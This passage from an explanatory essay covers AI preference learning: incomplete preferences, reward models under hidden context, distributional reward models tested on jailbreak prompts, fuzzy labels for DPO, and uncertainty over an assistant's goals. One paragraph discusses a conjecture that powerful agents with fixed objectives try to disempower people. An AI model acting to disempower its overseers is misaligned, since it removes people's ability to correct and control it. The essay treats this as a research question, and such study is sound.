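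The proposed remedy lets people say that they can't compare two options and lets the machine model several utility functions. Benavoli and colleagues show that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that no other action is better by the model's standard for incomplete preferences. When the machine is uncertain, this result is weaker than the one for a single utility function, because it permits deference without requiring it, though they regard the two results as essentially the same. Their model also needs a default, which is to keep the old plan unless the person finds the new option better. A woman who can't compare the train with the flight therefore keeps whichever she has already booked.

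The method uses a set of utility functions to represent a person's preferences and probability to represent uncertainty about which functions are in the set. In one test, a simulated person with two utility functions could keep more than one option from each menu. From 100 such choices, the program calculated a probability distribution over the pair of functions and recovered them well enough to reproduce her choices.

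### One score for many people

Developers of chatbots often ask people which of two answers they prefer. They use the choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The reward model usually uses the same formula as the Bayesian program that Wang and colleagues tested, in which a larger gap between two scores makes a person more likely to choose the higher-scoring option.

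People's choices can depend on something the model can't see, such as who they are or what they were told to judge. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They proved that the model's score then ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to university. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Suppose that information about a grant is worth 10 to the 20% of users who need it and −1 to the others. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons with answers that don't, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

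The Borda count also depends on which other answers people compared. Suppose 60% of raters rank answer A first, B second and C third, while the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third. If they compare only A and B, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score. If they also compare C, A wins 60% of comparisons against each of the other answers, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. B then gets the higher score, even though no rater has changed how they rank A and B.

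If hidden context affects every answer in the same random way, the score usually ranks answers by average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this ranking from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly someone prefers one answer to the other. Raters may also have an incentive to lie, because the score ranks answers by Borda count, which rewards strategic voting. But in Benavoli and colleagues' model, the person gains nothing by lying, because the machine serves only her.

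Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that give each answer a distribution of scores. The spread represents disagreement, which, unlike uncertainty from a lack of data, doesn't disappear as more data is added. They used a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. In the last row, each answer's score is the 1st percentile of its distribution.

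| Training labels and score | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution, ordinary scoring | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution, bottom 1% point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With ordinary scoring, the distribution did worse than the single score. The improvement came from the cautious rule, which requires a distribution.

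A developer could instead train several reward models and judge each answer by its lowest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that combining separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness requires knowing which standard each rater applied. It also requires a common scale. Here are invented scores for three answers to a dangerous request:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average | Lowest |
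|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 4 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Refusal | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The full instructions have the highest average score, and the safe partial answer has the highest minimum score. But the comparisons determine only differences between scores, so the developer could subtract 3 from every helpfulness score and fit the data equally well. The minimum scores would then be −2, −4 and −2.5, and the full instructions would have the highest. Minimax regret would select the safe partial answer in both cases.

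### Fuzzy labels for training

*FGD-Align*, a method that Pan, Yu and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, uses fuzzy numbers to keep more of the information in raters' judgements. It represents each judgement as a triangle on a scale from 0 to 1. "A is slightly better", for example, runs from 0.6 to 0.8 with a peak at 0.7, and a tie runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The method combines the raters' triangles for each criterion, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and then combines the criteria, giving more weight to those on which raters agree. Finally, it averages the positions of the resulting triangle's three corners on the scale to get a single number, μ.

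That number goes into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO treats the preferred answer as certainly better. Pan and colleagues' version minimises

−μ·log(P) − (1 − μ)·log(1 − P),

where P is the probability that the model gives to A being preferred. For any one pair, this is smallest when P equals μ, so the fuzzy number ends up as a target probability.

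The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained and then tested on 200 pairs on which raters agreed and 200 on which they disagreed. For the second group, the score measures how close the model's probabilities were to one half, from 0.5 for a model that is always certain to 1 for one that always gives even odds. SimPO in the table is a variant of DPO.

| Method | Accuracy where raters agree | Closeness to even odds where they disagree |
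|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.725 | 0.920 |
| DPO | 0.795 | 0.900 |
| SimPO | 0.895 | 0.597 |
| FGD-Align | 0.900 | 0.921 |

FGD-Align was more accurate than SimPO by only one pair in 200, but it was far less overconfident where people disagreed. In another test, Pan and colleagues combined labels from four language models in several ways and then used ordinary DPO. Accuracy was 78.5% with majority voting and with the Borda count, 81.5% with Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head wins, and 85.5% with the fuzzy method.

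The fuzziness itself probably didn't help. All five triangles are symmetrical and equally wide, and the published formulas average the corners of the final triangle, so replacing each triangle with its peak shouldn't change μ. Yet Pan and colleagues report that replacing the triangles with single numbers lowered accuracy from 90% to 85.5%. The difference may come from a detail of the program or from chance variation between training runs. Pan and colleagues also didn't test the obvious probabilistic alternative, which would set the target to 0.75 when three out of four raters prefer A.

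The method is meant to protect minority views, but its weighting can reduce their influence. It ranks raters by how close they are to the consensus and gives the most weight to those in the middle of the ranking. With four raters and the published settings, the middle two get about 42% of the weight each, and the most and least typical get 7% each. If three raters find A slightly better and one finds B clearly better, μ is about 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a plain average.

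Any single target also loses the reason for the uncertainty. If four raters call A and B a tie, their average is 0.5, and it is also 0.5 if two strongly prefer A and two strongly prefer B. A chatbot could reasonably give either answer in the first case, but in the second it might do better to ask what the user wants.

### A machine unsure of its own goals

A machine in an assistance game is uncertain about its own goal, because its goal is to do what a person wants and it doesn't fully know what that is. This seems to create a paradox. Suppose a program has to spend a bequest, and assigns a 60% probability to the donor having wanted a hospital and 40% to a library. It chooses the hospital. If it then treats this choice as evidence of its own goal, as it would treat a person's choice as evidence of theirs, it will become certain that the donor wanted a hospital, even though it has received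 no new information about what she wanted.

Bayes' rule doesn't support this update. A person's choice is evidence because she would probably have chosen differently if she had wanted something else. The program was acting on its probabilities, so it would have chosen the hospital whichever goal was correct. Its choice is equally likely under both hypotheses, and the probabilities should stay at 60% and 40%. This mistake can happen only if designers let the program learn from its own behaviour as though it already knew its goal. In Benavoli and colleagues' statement of the assistance game, human behaviour is the ultimate source of information.

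A second worry is that the program will stake everything on the likelier goal. If it spends a share x of the money on the hospital, and value is proportional to money, its expected utility is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x). This is highest when x is 1, so the library gets nothing. Other assumptions and rules divide the money differently:

| Rule | Share for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, value proportional to money | 100% |
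| Expected utility, value grows with the square root of money | 69% |
| Weighted bargaining, which maximises x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4 | 60% |
| Minimax regret, value proportional to money | 50% |

If the donor had one definite wish and value is proportional to money, spending everything on the hospital is reasonable, because a 60-40 split would lower expected utility from 0.6 to 0.52. But if she was torn between the two, or two donors disagreed, the 60% and 40% are the weights of competing claims, and a program that ignores the smaller claim fails to do what the donor or donors wanted.

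### Uncertain objectives, or something other than preferences

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that machines making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a complete ranking of outcomes. He starts from theorems in population ethics. In one, four plausible principles each require one population to be at least as good as the next, or better. These requirements form a cycle, so no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all four principles. He adds that learning from people doesn't avoid the problem, because the same conflicts appear in their choices.

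He proposes leaving some comparisons open. He proves that at least two in the cycle must then be open, because if only one were, transitivity would settle it from the others. He also considers giving probabilities to complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the n principles in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating each principle add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. With four principles, at least one must have a 25% or greater chance of being violated.

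Eckersley suggests that a machine should act only if the probability that its preferred option is best exceeds the runner-up's by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. With a margin of 0.3, the travel assistant would ask about the flight, because 0.6 and 0.4 differ by only 0.2. But this rule doesn't account for how often the woman makes mistakes or how much she could lose.

He also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The second conjecture is doubtful for agents that average over possible objectives. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an agent that can't learn more about its objective behaves exactly as if the average objective were certain. Uncertainty restrains an agent only if the agent expects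 to learn from other people or uses a decision rule other than averaging.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences are the right target for AI alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, so a list of choices doesn't show how someone would want a machine to act in a new situation. In their account, a person evaluates the options by separate standards, weighs those standards against each other where she can, and then decides. A utility function represents only the result, and using one assumes that the weighing always succeeds.

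Tan and colleagues recommend studying other ways to represent incomplete preferences, such as utilities with several components and interval-valued utilities. Intervals seem less promising because of Chang's objection that they represent small improvements poorly. Tan and colleagues still accept a single reward score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people are usually willing to trade one thing off against another. They think a single score fails for an assistant that helps someone with many parts of her life over many years, because her preferences will change and the assistant may influence how.

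They propose that such an assistant should follow standards for a good assistant that the people affected agree on. Preference uncertainty would remain, since a good assistant still has to work out which flight the woman would like. But the standards could give it a reason to ask her that doesn't weaken as it learns. Suppose people agree that assistants must always ask before spending money that can't be refunded. If the assistant is 95% sure that she wants the flight and she errs 10% of the time, asking is worth 0.85 and booking is worth 0.9. By the assistant's estimate, the rule leaves her 0.05 worse off each time, which she might gladly accept to keep making the decision herself.
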